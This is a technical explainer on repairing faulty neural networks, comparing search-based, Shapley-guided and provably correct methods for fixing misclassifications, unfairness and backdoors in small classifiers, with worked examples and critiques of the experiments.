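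The same trade-off was worse on Fashion-MNIST, where the most frequent mistake was to label shirts as T-shirts. On average, a patch corrected 38 shirts in the test set but made the network mislabel 27 other shirts and 47 T-shirts that it had labeled correctly before. Over all ten classes, it corrected 67 images and introduced 89 new errors, so the network became less accurate.

### Is the patch better than retraining?

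For comparison, Sohn and colleagues retrained the same networks on the same five failing and 200 passing images. These are the average results on the CIFAR-10 test images when the target was cats labelled as dogs:

| Test images | Arachne: fixed | Arachne: broken | Retraining: fixed | Retraining: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 90 | 6 | 200 | 4 |
| Dogs | 13 | 51 | 33 | 92 |
| Other eight classes | 3 | 41 | 316 | 356 |
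| All classes | 106 | 98 | 549 | 452 |

After retraining, the network classified 97 more images correctly than before, compared with 8 more for Arachne. Retraining also fixed more than twice as many cat images and broke fewer images for each one it fixed (0.82 compared with 0.92). It is the better choice for anyone who only wants fewer mistakes, such as the operator of a service that sorts holiday photos.

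Arachne's advantage is that it does less damage than retraining, and the damage is easier to predict. Its negative flip rate was about 1%, compared with 4.5% for retraining. Outside cats and dogs, it caused 41 new misclassifications, while retraining caused 356, including about 89 horses and 80 cars. A team that had already tested and approved the other eight classes would have much less work to repeat after Arachne's patch, and would know to look for most of the new errors among the dogs.

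Sohn and colleagues counted a run of Arachne or retraining as successful only if it fixed at least one failing image and broke none of the 200 passing ones, which favours small changes. For the second most frequent confusion on CIFAR-10, birds labelled as deer, retraining fixed 75% of the failing images and Arachne fixed 44%. But retraining succeeded in only 20% of runs, compared with 80% for Arachne, because it usually broke one or two passing images. On traffic signs, Arachne also fixed more of the failing images, for example 52% compared with 10% for retraining on the second most frequent confusion.

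Two features of the experiment probably made retraining look better than it is. The networks had not finished training, so any further training was likely to help them. The researchers also stopped retraining when accuracy on the test images began to fall, so they tuned it on the same images they later used to judge it. But retraining used only 205 images, which is very few, and an engineer with the full training set would probably cause fewer new errors on images of horses and cars.

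Both methods made the network misclassify a few cat images that it had previously classified correctly, so neither would satisfy Fujitsu's strictest customers, who accept no new errors in the class under repair. Nakagawa and colleagues, who ran that trial, leave repairing more images without such errors for future work. They also want to reduce the number of settings engineers have to tune.

Arachne's patch suits users for whom mistaking one class for another is much worse than the reverse. Sohn and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reads a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit. To prevent that, an engineer might accept some speed-limit signs being read as stop signs, at least until there is time to retrain properly. The patch helps much less if confusing dogs with cats is just as bad as confusing cats with dogs.

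### Differential evolution

In the 2022 revision of Arachne, Sohn and colleagues replaced PSO with differential evolution, another search method that compares candidates without using gradients. It has no velocities or best positions. For each current candidate X, the algorithm picks three other candidates at random, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and builds a trial candidate V from them, one weight at a time:

vᵢ = x₁,ᵢ + F·(x₂,ᵢ − x₃,ᵢ)

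If the three candidates have the values 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 for some weight, and F is 0.7, the trial value is 0.6 + 0.7·(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.95. Arachne draws a new F between 0.5 and 1 in every generation. Each weight takes its trial value with probability 0.7 and otherwise keeps its value from X, though at least one weight always changes. V replaces X if V's fitness is equal or higher.

A candidate can therefore never get worse from one generation to the next, whereas a particle in PSO often moves to a worse position, and only the stored best positions never get worse. The step size also adjusts automatically because it depends on the differences between candidates. The steps are large while the candidates are far apart, so the search covers a wide area, and they shrink as the candidates gather in a good region.

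Sohn and colleagues say they switched to differential evolution because it is known for speed and accuracy on problems with continuous numbers and was originally designed for functions of many real-valued variables. It does tend to beat PSO on standard optimisation problems. But they did not compare the two methods on the same repair, and they changed the localisation rule, the fitness function and the test networks at the same time, so their results don't show how much the new search method contributed.

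The new fitness function probably matters at least as much. An input scores 1 if the patched network classifies it correctly and 1/(loss + 1) if not. The fitness is the total score of the passing inputs plus α times the total score of the failing inputs, where α is normally 10. Fixing an image with a loss of 2 then adds 10·(1 − 1/3) ≈ 6.7, while breaking a passing image subtracts less than 1. The search can therefore accept a patch that breaks six images to fix one, whereas under the 2019 formula it tended to reject a patch that broke even one.

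On CIFAR-10, again for cats labelled as dogs, patches made with α = 10 raised accuracy on unseen cats by 40 percentage points and lowered it on dogs by 37. With α = 1, the patches fixed only 5.7% of the cats and broke 3.8% of the dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, α = 10 gained about 19 points on shirts and lost 24 on T-shirts. An engineer can use α to choose how much accuracy to trade between the two classes, but changing it did not make the trade much more favourable.

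Sohn and colleagues tested the revised Arachne against Apricot, a repair method that adjusts the weights using other networks, each trained on part of the training data, and retrains as it goes. Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes to repair the most frequent confusion in each of five image classifiers. Apricot took about 1.6 to 9.6 hours, even though the researchers had shortened its training. It also corrected fewer of the targeted errors. But Arachne lowered overall test accuracy in 13 of 15 repairs, by up to 2.4 points, while Apricot sometimes raised it.

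In the same experiment, the researchers compared search with gradients more directly. They froze every weight except those Arachne had selected and trained the selected weights with ordinary gradient steps. The number of targeted errors almost never changed. The researchers suspect the loss varies too unevenly for gradient steps to make progress, a problem that differential evolution can avoid.

A simpler explanation may be that this training hardly moved the weights, perhaps because its steps were too small. On the Fashion-MNIST and traffic-sign networks, accuracy was the same to four decimal places before and after training for all three confusions. It would have been fairer to try several learning rates before concluding that gradients fail on so few weights.

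The method also works outside image classification. Sohn and colleagues repaired a network that sorts tweets about airlines into positive, neutral and negative, and reduced its most frequent mistake, labelling negative tweets as neutral. The repair mostly corrected tweets that human labellers had classified confidently, and the tweets it missed were more often ambiguous.

The search may work less well on larger networks. Arachne uses a population of 100 candidates, following a rule of thumb for problems with fewer than 30 variables. *RepTran* (2026) repairs Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and keeps Arachne's settings for differential evolution, including the population size. It selects as many as 944 weights in the last block of layers and allows at most 50 generations, half of Arachne's limit. A hundred candidates can cover only a tiny part of a space with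 944 dimensions, so the result probably depends heavily on where the candidates start.

### A biased gender classifier

Sohn and colleagues also used the 2022 version of Arachne on a fairness fault. They trained a classifier to label faces as male or female on Labelled Faces in the Wild, which has 13,233 portraits, only 22% of them showing women. The network misclassified 13.2% of the women in the test data and 2.7% of the men. They gave Arachne 18 misclassified women as failing inputs and every correctly classified face in half of the test set as passing inputs, and lowered α to 2.

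They report that accuracy on women rose from 86.8% to 88.8%. Their detailed results give a slightly smaller gain, with the error rate for women falling from 13.2% to 11.5% on average over 30 attempts. The error rate for men doubled, from 2.7% to 5.6%.

The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 10.5 points to 5.9, but more than half of that change came from the classifier getting worse for men. Among 1,000 faces with the same mix as the dataset, the patch would classify about 4 more women correctly and about 23 more men incorrectly. Total errors would rise even if half of the faces were women, because men lost 2.9 points and women gained only 1.7.

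If the aim of fairness is to make the two error rates more equal, the patch helps, but it gives a woman whose photograph the classifier gets wrong only a small chance of a better result. Sohn and colleagues argue that fairness is a good use for Arachne because an operator may need to rebalance a network quickly, even if this makes it less accurate. An operator could also rebalance the classifier by lowering the score at which it answers "female", a change to a single number that would reduce errors on women and increase errors on men. Sohn and colleagues did not compare the patch with this simpler adjustment.

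## How is a repair aimed at a property instead of single errors?

To aim a repair at a property, an engineer chooses a number that measures how badly the network violates a requirement, then searches for changes that lower it. Unfairness requires this approach because a network can be unfair even when no single prediction looks wrong. Backdoors do produce individual wrong answers, but an engineer wants to stop the behaviour on every input with the trigger, including inputs that nobody has collected.

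### Three properties

CARE, the 2022 method that ranks neurons by holding each at a fixed value, handles three kinds of property. For each, Sun and colleagues define a rate that should not exceed a limit, ξ.

The fairness property concerns groups. For any prediction l and any two groups a and b, such as women and men, it requires

|P(prediction is l, given group a) − P(prediction is l, given group b)| ≤ ξ

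If an income predictor gives the favourable answer to 24% of men and 22.7% of women, the difference is 1.3 percentage points. Fairness defined by this difference does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so a network that gave the favourable answer to a random 24% of each group would count as fair.

For a backdoor, the rate is the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's target class.

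The third property is a safety rule for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 small networks. Each network takes five sensor readings and gives one of five instructions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A rule specifies which instructions are acceptable in a whole region of situations. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) includes a rule that requires "strong left" whenever the other aircraft is 499 feet away and the angles and speeds fall within certain ranges. The violation rate is the share of inputs for which the network breaks the rule.

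### One score for two goals

A network that gives everybody the same answer is perfectly fair and useless, so CARE's search also has to protect accuracy. Its particle swarm minimises this fitness function:

fitness = (1 − α) × misbehaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of accuracy. In this invented example, the original network misbehaves on 10% of inputs and is 90% accurate, and the swarm has found two patches:

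| Candidate | Misbehaviour | Accuracy | Fitness at α = 0.2 | Fitness at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10% | 90% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Strong patch | 2% | 85% | 0.046 | 0.124 |
| Mild patch | 5% | 89% | 0.062 | 0.098 |

The strong patch scores better at α = 0.2. At α = 0.8 the mild patch scores better, and the strong one scores worse than the unpatched network. The two patches tie at α ≈ 0.43. The search accepts a one-point loss of accuracy only if misbehaviour falls by more than α/(1 − α) points, which is a quarter of a point at α = 0.2 and four points at α = 0.8. Arachne's α has the opposite effect. It multiplies the score of the failing inputs, so raising it makes the repair more aggressive.

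Sun and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. On a network that predicts which bank customers will open a deposit account, the difference between age groups fell from 5.4 points to 0.1 at α = 0.1, but only to 3.7 at α = 0.9. On the income network, accuracy fell by five points at α = 0.2. The choice of α mattered much less for backdoors, where accuracy fell by less than a point at every value.

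They picked a separate α for each task, between 0.1 and 0.8, after seeing these results. An engineer would have to run several repairs to do the same, and Sun and colleagues leave choosing α automatically to future work. *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats removing the fault and preserving performance as separate objectives. This kind of search usually returns a range of patches with different trade-offs, so the engineer can compare them before choosing one.

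### Pairs of people and groups of people

To measure misbehaviour for fairness in its fitness function, CARE samples many people, makes a copy of each with only the protected feature changed, and counts the pairs that receive different predictions. This measure differs from the fairness property itself, which is defined by a difference between groups.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 pairs of inputs that differ only in gender. In 40 pairs only the man gets the favourable answer, and in 27 only the woman does. The group difference is (40 − 27)/1,000, or 1.3 points, but the misbehaviour, meaning the share of pairs whose answer depends on gender, is 67/1,000, or 6.7%. A patch that reduced the 40 to 27 would remove the group difference but still leave 54 pairs whose answer depends on gender.

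On such a sample, the group difference can never exceed the share of unequal pairs, so counting pairs is the stricter measure. But this holds only because CARE draws each feature independently. In a real population, gender is related to occupation and working hours, so a network that ignores gender can still favour men through those features. Neither the pairs nor CARE's sampled group difference would detect this.

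### The income predictor after repair

In Sun and colleagues' income example, the difference between women and men started at 1.30 points, above the limit of 1 point. The search for new weights for the 13 selected neurons used α = 0.8 and 20 particles. It stopped at the 17th iteration, after ten iterations without improvement. The repair reduced the difference to 0.7 points and lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%.

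The swarm started from the original weights, so its best patch should score no worse than they did. At α = 0.8, a two-point loss of accuracy has to be offset by a drop of at least eight points in misbehaviour. If the search worked as described, the patch therefore made the network treat at least another 8% of the sampled pairs equally, a much larger change than one would expect from the group difference.

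It is less clear whether the patch was worthwhile. It reduced the difference by 6 favourable answers per 1,000 people but added about 20 wrong predictions per 1,000. Sun and colleagues say that a limit of 1 point is probably too strict for real use, and this network would have needed no repair under a limit of 5 points.

### CARE's results

Sun and colleagues tested CARE on nine networks. Three of them make predictions about people, and the repairs covered six combinations of network and protected feature:

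| Network | Feature | Group difference before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Race | 4.31 points | 1.19 | 88% | 85% |
| Income | Age | 3.31 | 2.30 | 88% | 86% |
| Income | Gender | 1.30 | 0.70 | 88% | 86% |
| Credit | Age | 6.59 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Credit | Gender | 5.24 | 3.74 | 100% | 100% |
| Bank deposits | Age | 5.44 | 0.28 | 92% | 91% |

The average reduction is 61.9%, but only three of the six repairs met the experiment's 1-point limit. All six cases meet a 5-point limit, but three already met it before the repair. An average reduction therefore may not show whether the network now satisfies the property. The credit network's perfect accuracy suggests that it was tested on examples it had memorised in training, because nobody can predict credit risk without error. If so, the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the repair did no harm.

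An earlier fairness method, which models the network as a Markov chain to find sensitive neurons, reduced the differences by 45.1% on average. It lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 1.7 for CARE.

To test backdoor repair, Sun and colleagues trained three image classifiers on data in which some pictures had a small white square in the bottom right corner. The attack worked on more than 98% of images before repair and on less than 1% afterwards. Accuracy stayed almost the same on traffic signs, fell by less than one percentage point on handwritten digits and rose slightly on clothes. But they judged the repair on the same test images that the search had used to measure attack success, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair works on other images.

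One experiment repaired three ACAS Xu networks, each of which broke a different rule. For each network, it used 10,000 sampled inputs that violated the rule and 10,000 that the network handled correctly. After repair, the violation rate on the first set fell from 100% to 0.65%, 0% and 0.01% for the three networks, and no violations appeared in the second set. The starting rate was 100% because the first set contained only violations, not because the networks broke the rules on every input.

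These networks are small. Those that make predictions about people have fewer than 150 neurons each, and the aircraft networks have 305. The image classifiers have between about 32,000 and 108,000, but CARE changed neurons only in their last, fully connected layers. Each repair took two to nine minutes on a two-core processor.

### Which trigger did the repair remove?

Someone who receives a network with a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so Sun and colleagues assumed that CARE would have to reconstruct it. They used Neural Cleanse, a method that looks for a shortcut into one class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the steps:

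1. For one class, find the smallest change that makes the network assign images of all other classes to it.
2. Repeat this for every class.
3. Check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest. If so, treat it as the attacker's target and the change as the trigger.

Suppose the smallest changes for five classes have sizes 95, 100, 105, 110 and 15. The median size is 100, and the median distance from 100 is 5. The fifth class is 85 below the median, which is 17 times the median distance, so it is a clear outlier.

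The small change this procedure finds may not be the attacker's white square. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, reports that reconstructed triggers often differ from the original, and even from each other across runs of the same method. When engineers retrain a network to ignore a mismatched trigger, the original can still succeed at a considerable rate. The method also works less well on large triggers.

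Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructed triggers look different from the real ones. They still used the reconstructed triggers to measure how often the attack succeeded after the repair, so a rate below 1% shows that the network no longer responds to those patterns. Testing the white square, which they had planted themselves, would have given much better evidence.

### Sampling is not proof

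Finding no violations in 10,000 random samples limits how common violations can be. If the true violation rate were above about 0.03%, a sample of that size would contain a violation at least 95% of the time. But the test can't rule out a small region where the network always gives the wrong instruction, and an aircraft could fly into that region.

Verification tools can check every point in a region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool of the same name that either proves a rule for an ACAS Xu network or finds an input that breaks it. This can be slow. In one case, it took about four hours to prove that no small change to one input would alter the network's instruction, whereas CARE repaired an entire aircraft network in three to eight minutes. At four hours each, verifying hundreds of candidates during a search would take too long, although an engineer could still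 try to verify the final patch. Other methods, including the one in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), build the guarantee into the repair.

### SHARPEN's Shapley values

In April 2026, a different team (Sun, Chen and colleagues) proposed SHARPEN in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. SHARPEN changes both steps of CARE by choosing neurons by their Shapley values and replacing particle swarm search with an optimiser called CMA-ES.

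Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose either of two neurons can trigger a backdoor alone. A test that disables one neuron at a time would give both a score of zero. A neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution when the neurons are added one by one, in every possible order. Whichever of the two comes first contributes the whole backdoor and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of one half.

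The number of combinations doubles with every added neuron, so exact contributions are impractical to compute for real networks. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated them by sampling, and removed the filters (groups of weights that scan an image for a pattern) most responsible for biased face recognition. SHARPEN uses a faster approximation, Deep SHAP, which compares a network's activations with those on a set of reference inputs and computes all the contributions in one backward pass. This pass is similar to a gradient calculation, so SHARPEN avoids such calculations only in its search for new weights.

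To find a backdoor, SHARPEN runs the same triggered image through the faulty network and through a clean version from before the attack. A neuron's score is the difference between its two contributions:

score = |contribution in the faulty network − contribution in the clean network|

SHARPEN first averages these scores over each layer to find the most suspicious layers, then ranks the neurons inside them. In VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, the last two fully connected layers scored highest for one backdoor. Sun, Chen and colleagues also selected two of the later convolutional layers, which scan the image with filters. Within a suspicious filter, SHARPEN finds the weights whose products with their inputs are largest.

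The choice of neurons made a large difference. On VGG13, a similar network with 13 layers of weights, changing the top-ranked neurons reduced a backdoor's success rate by 99%, while changing the same number of random neurons reduced it by 0.5%. For racial unfairness in an income predictor, the reductions were 91% and 36%. Changing random neurons also reduced unfairness considerably in CARE's experiments, so repairing this kind of fault seems to depend less on finding particular neurons.

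### Weights that have to change together

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns which weights should change together. It draws candidates from a normal distribution:

x = m + σ · N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the search, σ is the overall step size, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how changes to different weights are related. The algorithm tests a batch of candidates, moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, and adjusts C so that the next batch spreads further in directions that produced good candidates (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*).

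The cat-and-dog network from the introduction shows why this can help. Suppose that a search may change only the weight on h₂, originally −2, and the last bias, originally 0. No value of either number alone gets all three pictures right, but many pairs do:

| Weight on h₂ | Last bias | Score for A (cat) | Score for B (dog) | Score for C (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
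| 0.5 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.05 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −1.7 | +0.3 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 (wrong) |
| 0 | −1.7 | −0.7 (wrong) | −1.7 | −0.9 |

The first three patches work and lie on a line along which the bias falls as the weight rises. The last two take their weight from one working patch and their bias from another, and both fail. PSO can easily produce such mixtures because it usually draws separate random numbers for the weight and the bias. After the first three patches did well, CMA-ES would make the covariance of weight and bias negative, so most new candidates with a higher weight would also have a lower bias.

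*Impacts of invariance in search* (Hansen, Ros and colleagues, 2011) compared PSO and CMA-ES on mathematical test functions that are much steeper in some directions than in others. When each variable could be set independently, PSO needed up to five times fewer evaluations than CMA-ES. When the same functions were rotated so that the variables interacted, CMA-ES performed as before, but PSO became slower by orders of magnitude.

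CMA-ES is a sensible choice because the weights in a neural network interact. But its covariance matrix grows quickly with the number of weights, reaching about 500,000 separate entries for 1,000 weights, so it depends on localisation to limit how many weights it searches over.

SHARPEN's experiments don't compare CMA-ES with PSO on the same selected neurons. Sun, Chen and colleagues did compare CMA-ES with RACOS, which searches within shrinking ranges of values, on five fairness tasks. RACOS reduced unfairness by 87.4% on average and accuracy by 3.0%, compared with 78.1% and 1.8% for CMA-ES. They prefer CMA-ES because it preserves more accuracy. However, elsewhere they rank methods by the reduction in the fault minus the accuracy loss, and RACOS scores higher on that measure, 84.4 to 76.2.

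SHARPEN's search minimises the sum of four terms: the remaining fault, any loss of accuracy, the difference between activations on triggered and clean images, and the size of the changes to the weights. An engineer therefore has to balance several settings, whereas CARE has only α.

### SHARPEN against CARE, INNER and IDNN

Sun, Chen and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in each of three image classifiers. One used a visible block of pixels, one a faint watermark and one a slight warping of the image. They used 1,000 test images for the repair and judged it on the rest, which is a fairer test than CARE's. These are the average scores, where 100 would mean removing the backdoor completely at no cost in accuracy:

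| Network | Images | CARE | INNER | SHARPEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 97.8 |
| ResNet18 | Traffic signs | 90.1 | 94.0 | 104.6 |
| VGG16 | Ten ImageNet classes | −1.4 | 75.4 | 86.6 |

On VGG16, CARE reduced the attacks' success by less than 2% and took about 11 hours, while SHARPEN took three minutes. A rival team ran this test and may not have found the best settings for CARE, but scoring neurons one at a time would be slow on a network this large with any settings.

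SHARPEN's advertised lead of 10.56 over INNER, which selects neurons with a probe, comes from ResNet18 alone. On the other two networks, the strongest competitor was APRNN, which has provable guarantees, and SHARPEN led by 4.6 and 3.5. One of INNER's results on ResNet18 also looks wrong, because an accuracy gain of 19.9% on a network that started at 86.9% would take it above 100%.

The combined score can hide serious weaknesses. When SHARPEN removed the pixel-block backdoor from VGG16, the network's accuracy fell by 11.3%. The watermark attack still worked on about 13% of images after the repair, so the network would not meet CARE's definition of backdoor-free if the limit on the attack's success rate were any lower than that.

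For fairness, SHARPEN's closest competitor was IDNN, which freezes the outputs of suspicious neurons instead of changing their weights. Over five tasks on income and credit data, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78% with a 1.8% loss of accuracy, while IDNN reduced it by 68% with a 4.0% loss. CARE's average score was well below both. These percentages aren't comparable with those in CARE's own paper, because SHARPEN measures unfairness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are.

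SHARPEN also reduced the success of adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause a mistake, by 95% on VGG13 and 99.8% on ResNet18. Its average score was 96.9, compared with 91.1 for CARE and 80.7 for INNER. But the test images came from the same collection of successful attacks as the images used for the repair, and an attacker could design new attacks against the repaired network. The results are therefore weak evidence of robustness as Katz and colleagues define it, which requires that no small change to an input alters the answer.

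### The clean reference model

SHARPEN needs a clean version of the network to find a backdoor. Sun, Chen and colleagues had one in their experiments because they trained each classifier normally for 100 passes through the data, then for 10 more with backdoored images mixed in. Someone who downloads a network that already contains a backdoor has no clean version. CARE does not need one, so SHARPEN had information in the comparison that CARE lacked.

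An engineer who has the clean version of the network could often restore it instead of repairing the backdoored one. ResNet18 was 99% accurate in the adversarial tests, where it had no backdoor, but only about 87% accurate after the backdoor training. SHARPEN's repairs raised that to at most about 94%. If the clean reference was as accurate as the network in the adversarial tests, restoring it would have been safer and more accurate. Repair makes more sense when the later training also taught the network something worth keeping, for example if a company updated its classifier with new data and some of it turned out to be poisoned.

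An unfair network usually has no earlier fair version to compare it with. Sun, Chen and colleagues explain the comparison in detail only for backdoors, so it is unclear what they compare the network with in their fairness repairs.

The SHARPEN paper describes the computation needed to estimate Shapley values as the method's main limitation on large models. Testing candidate repairs also takes more computation on these models. *Attention Pruning* makes language models fairer by switching off some of their attention heads (the components that relate words to one another). Testing every combination of heads on a model with billions of weights would take too much computation, so the method trains small substitute networks to predict how each combination would affect fairness and performance, then uses these predictions in its search.

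## When can a repair be proved correct?

An engineer can prove a repair correct if the requirement is precise and some calculation covers every input the requirement applies to. If it applies to a list of inputs, such as 50 misread traffic signs, the repaired network is easy to check by running it on the whole list, but finding a patch that works is hard. If it applies to a region, such as all sensor readings within certain ranges, testing samples can never cover every input, because the region contains infinitely many.

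*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives the usual definition of verification: for a network F, a set of inputs X and a property P, decide whether P holds at every input in X. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, although verification tools have improved quickly in recent years. Repair also requires the engineer to find a network that passes verification.

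### Networks made of straight pieces

Most provable repair methods rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is an activation function that replaces negative sums with zero, and a neuron is active when its sum is positive. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network's output is a linear formula, meaning fixed multiples of the inputs plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into regions, one for each combination of active neurons, with one linear formula in each region.

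The cat-and-dog network from the introduction has four such regions:

| Active neurons | Score |
|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 2 − 3x₂ |
| h₁ only | 2x₁ − x₂ |
| h₂ only | 2 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| Neither | 0 |

Pictures A and C lie in the region where both neurons are active, and picture B lies where only h₂ is.

Inside a region with straight edges, a linear formula takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so an engineer can prove that the score stays below a limit throughout the region by checking only the corners. But a network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active neurons, and a patch can move the edges of the regions.

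### PRDNN's two copies of the network

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows how a patch moves these edges in an example network with one input x between −1 and 2 and three hidden neurons. The third neuron computes max(0, x − 1), so it becomes active at x = 1. Doubling its weight gives max(0, 2x − 1), which is steeper and becomes active at x = 0.5. Because one weight controls both the slope and the point of activation, the output does not change in a simple way as the weight changes. Finding new weights for even a single layer is NP-hard in general, except when it is the last layer and has no activation function.

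PRDNN separates the two effects by making two copies of the network. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The other, the value channel, computes the output. Each neuron in the value channel passes on its sum, even a negative one, if its counterpart in the activation channel is active, and passes on zero otherwise. Both copies start with the same weights, so together they initially give the same output as the original network.

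The repair then changes one layer of the value channel. Since this does not affect which neurons are active, the output for any input is a linear function of the changes. Finding the smallest changes that satisfy the requirement is therefore a linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

In the published example, the network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repaired network should output between −1 and −0.8 at the first input and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x to the three hidden neurons, and Δ₄ the change to the third neuron's bias. Only the second neuron is active at 0.5, and the second and third are active at 1.5, so the constraints are

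−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The solution takes three steps:

1. The first line requires Δ₂ to be between 0.6 and 1. Raising Δ₂ lowers the output at 1.5, which is already too low, so the best choice is 0.6.
2. The second line then requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7.
3. A unit of Δ₃ contributes 1.5 to this sum and a unit of Δ₄ only 1. The cheapest solution is therefore Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0.

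Δ₁ affects neither input and stays at 0. The sizes of the changes add up to about 1.73, and no smaller total satisfies both lines.

The new outputs are exactly −0.8 and −0.2, so both are at the edge of the allowed range. A smallest repair typically changes the network only enough to meet the requirement, so rounding can break it. If an engineer stores Δ₃ as 1.13, the output at 1.5 becomes −0.205 and the repair fails. Requiring a small safety margin avoids this.

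PRDNN can also prove that a repair is impossible. If the linear programme has no solution, no change to the chosen layer of the value channel meets the requirement. A failed particle swarm search or training run does not prove this, because other settings might have worked.

The method also has drawbacks. It doubles the number of weights, and it can introduce jumps in the network's output. The original network in the example had no jumps, but after the repair the third neuron contributes 1.13 as soon as it becomes active, so the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1.

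### From points to regions

PRDNN can extend a guarantee from listed points to a region because changes to the value channel do not move the edges of the linear regions. Suppose the output has to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network is linear from 0.5 to 1 and again from 1 to 1.5, so it is enough to constrain the endpoints of both intervals. The point x = 1 needs two constraints, one for each side, because the repaired network may jump there. The smallest repair, Δ₂ = −0.2, gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with straight lines in between.

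Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using provable repair on a handwritten-digit classifier whose accuracy fell from 96.5% on clean images to 20% on images with added fog. Every point on the straight line from a clean image to its foggy version is the same digit with a different amount of fog, so a repair along the whole line covers every amount in between. For activation functions that aren't piecewise linear, PRDNN can guarantee a repair only at listed points, because the network has no linear regions.

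A line crosses relatively few linear regions, but the number grows quickly with dimension. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the regions for lines and two-dimensional surfaces. If all 784 pixels of a digit can vary a little, the surrounding box alone has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. APRNN, a later method that preserves the network's architecture instead of adding a second channel, has the same difficulty. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that it too guarantees a region by constraining the outputs at its corners.

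### The smallest patch is not always the safest

Provable methods often look for the smallest change in the weights, in the hope that the network will behave as before on other inputs. This can fail, as the cat-and-dog network shows. In this example, a patch can change only the last layer, and its size is the sum of the absolute changes it makes. Picture A, the misclassified cat, needs its score raised by just over 1, and the smallest patches that do this have a size of just over 1. They can raise the weight on h₁, the weight on h₂, the last bias or any mixture of them. With any of these patches, the network misclassifies picture C, a dog that it previously classified correctly.

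If the engineer adds pictures B and C to the requirement, the smallest patch has a size of just over 2, twice that of the earlier patch. It raises the weight on h₂ from −2 to about −0.5, lowers the last bias to about −0.5, and gets all three pictures right. A weight's influence depends on the activations that reach it, so the size of a change is a poor guide to how many answers it affects.

PRDNN's example has the same problem. The requirement covers only x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, but the smallest repair changes the output for every positive x.

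MDNN, which Goldberger and colleagues proposed in 2020, repairs a network by using a verification tool to find the smallest sufficient change to its output layer. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), Fu and Li examined networks that MDNN had repaired to remove watermarks, which are planted answers to chosen images that let an owner recognise a stolen copy. The repair removed every watermark, but removing 25 of them cut a digit classifier's test accuracy from 96.8% to 6.7%, which is worse than guessing.

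Changing several layers instead of one can make a patch smaller. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) presents 3M-DNN, which cuts the network into sub-networks. It tries new activations at each cut, uses a verification tool to find the smallest one-layer change that produces them in each sub-network, and adds up the sizes of these changes. In the paper's small example, the outputs for one input are 11 and −11, and the second must exceed the first by at least 0.1. The smallest one-layer change has size 2.21. Changing two layers reduces the total to 2.11, because a change of 0.01 early in the network switches off a large activation later.

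There are infinitely many activations to try, so the search runs until a time limit and returns the smallest patch it has found. The patch is guaranteed to be correct on the listed inputs, but it may not be the smallest possible. Verification is also slow, so You and colleagues limited 3M-DNN to repairing one sub-network in each model they tested.

### REASSURE's local patch

Fu and Li argue that a repair should limit the change in the network's outputs rather than the change in its weights. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that is active only in and very near the faulty linear region.

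Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

The output should stay between 0 and 2. It breaks this rule only in the region where both terms are active, where y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. REASSURE repairs the region as follows:

1. It finds a linear correction p that brings the output into the allowed range at every corner of the region. Among all such corrections, it chooses one whose largest value is as small as possible. This is another linear programme.
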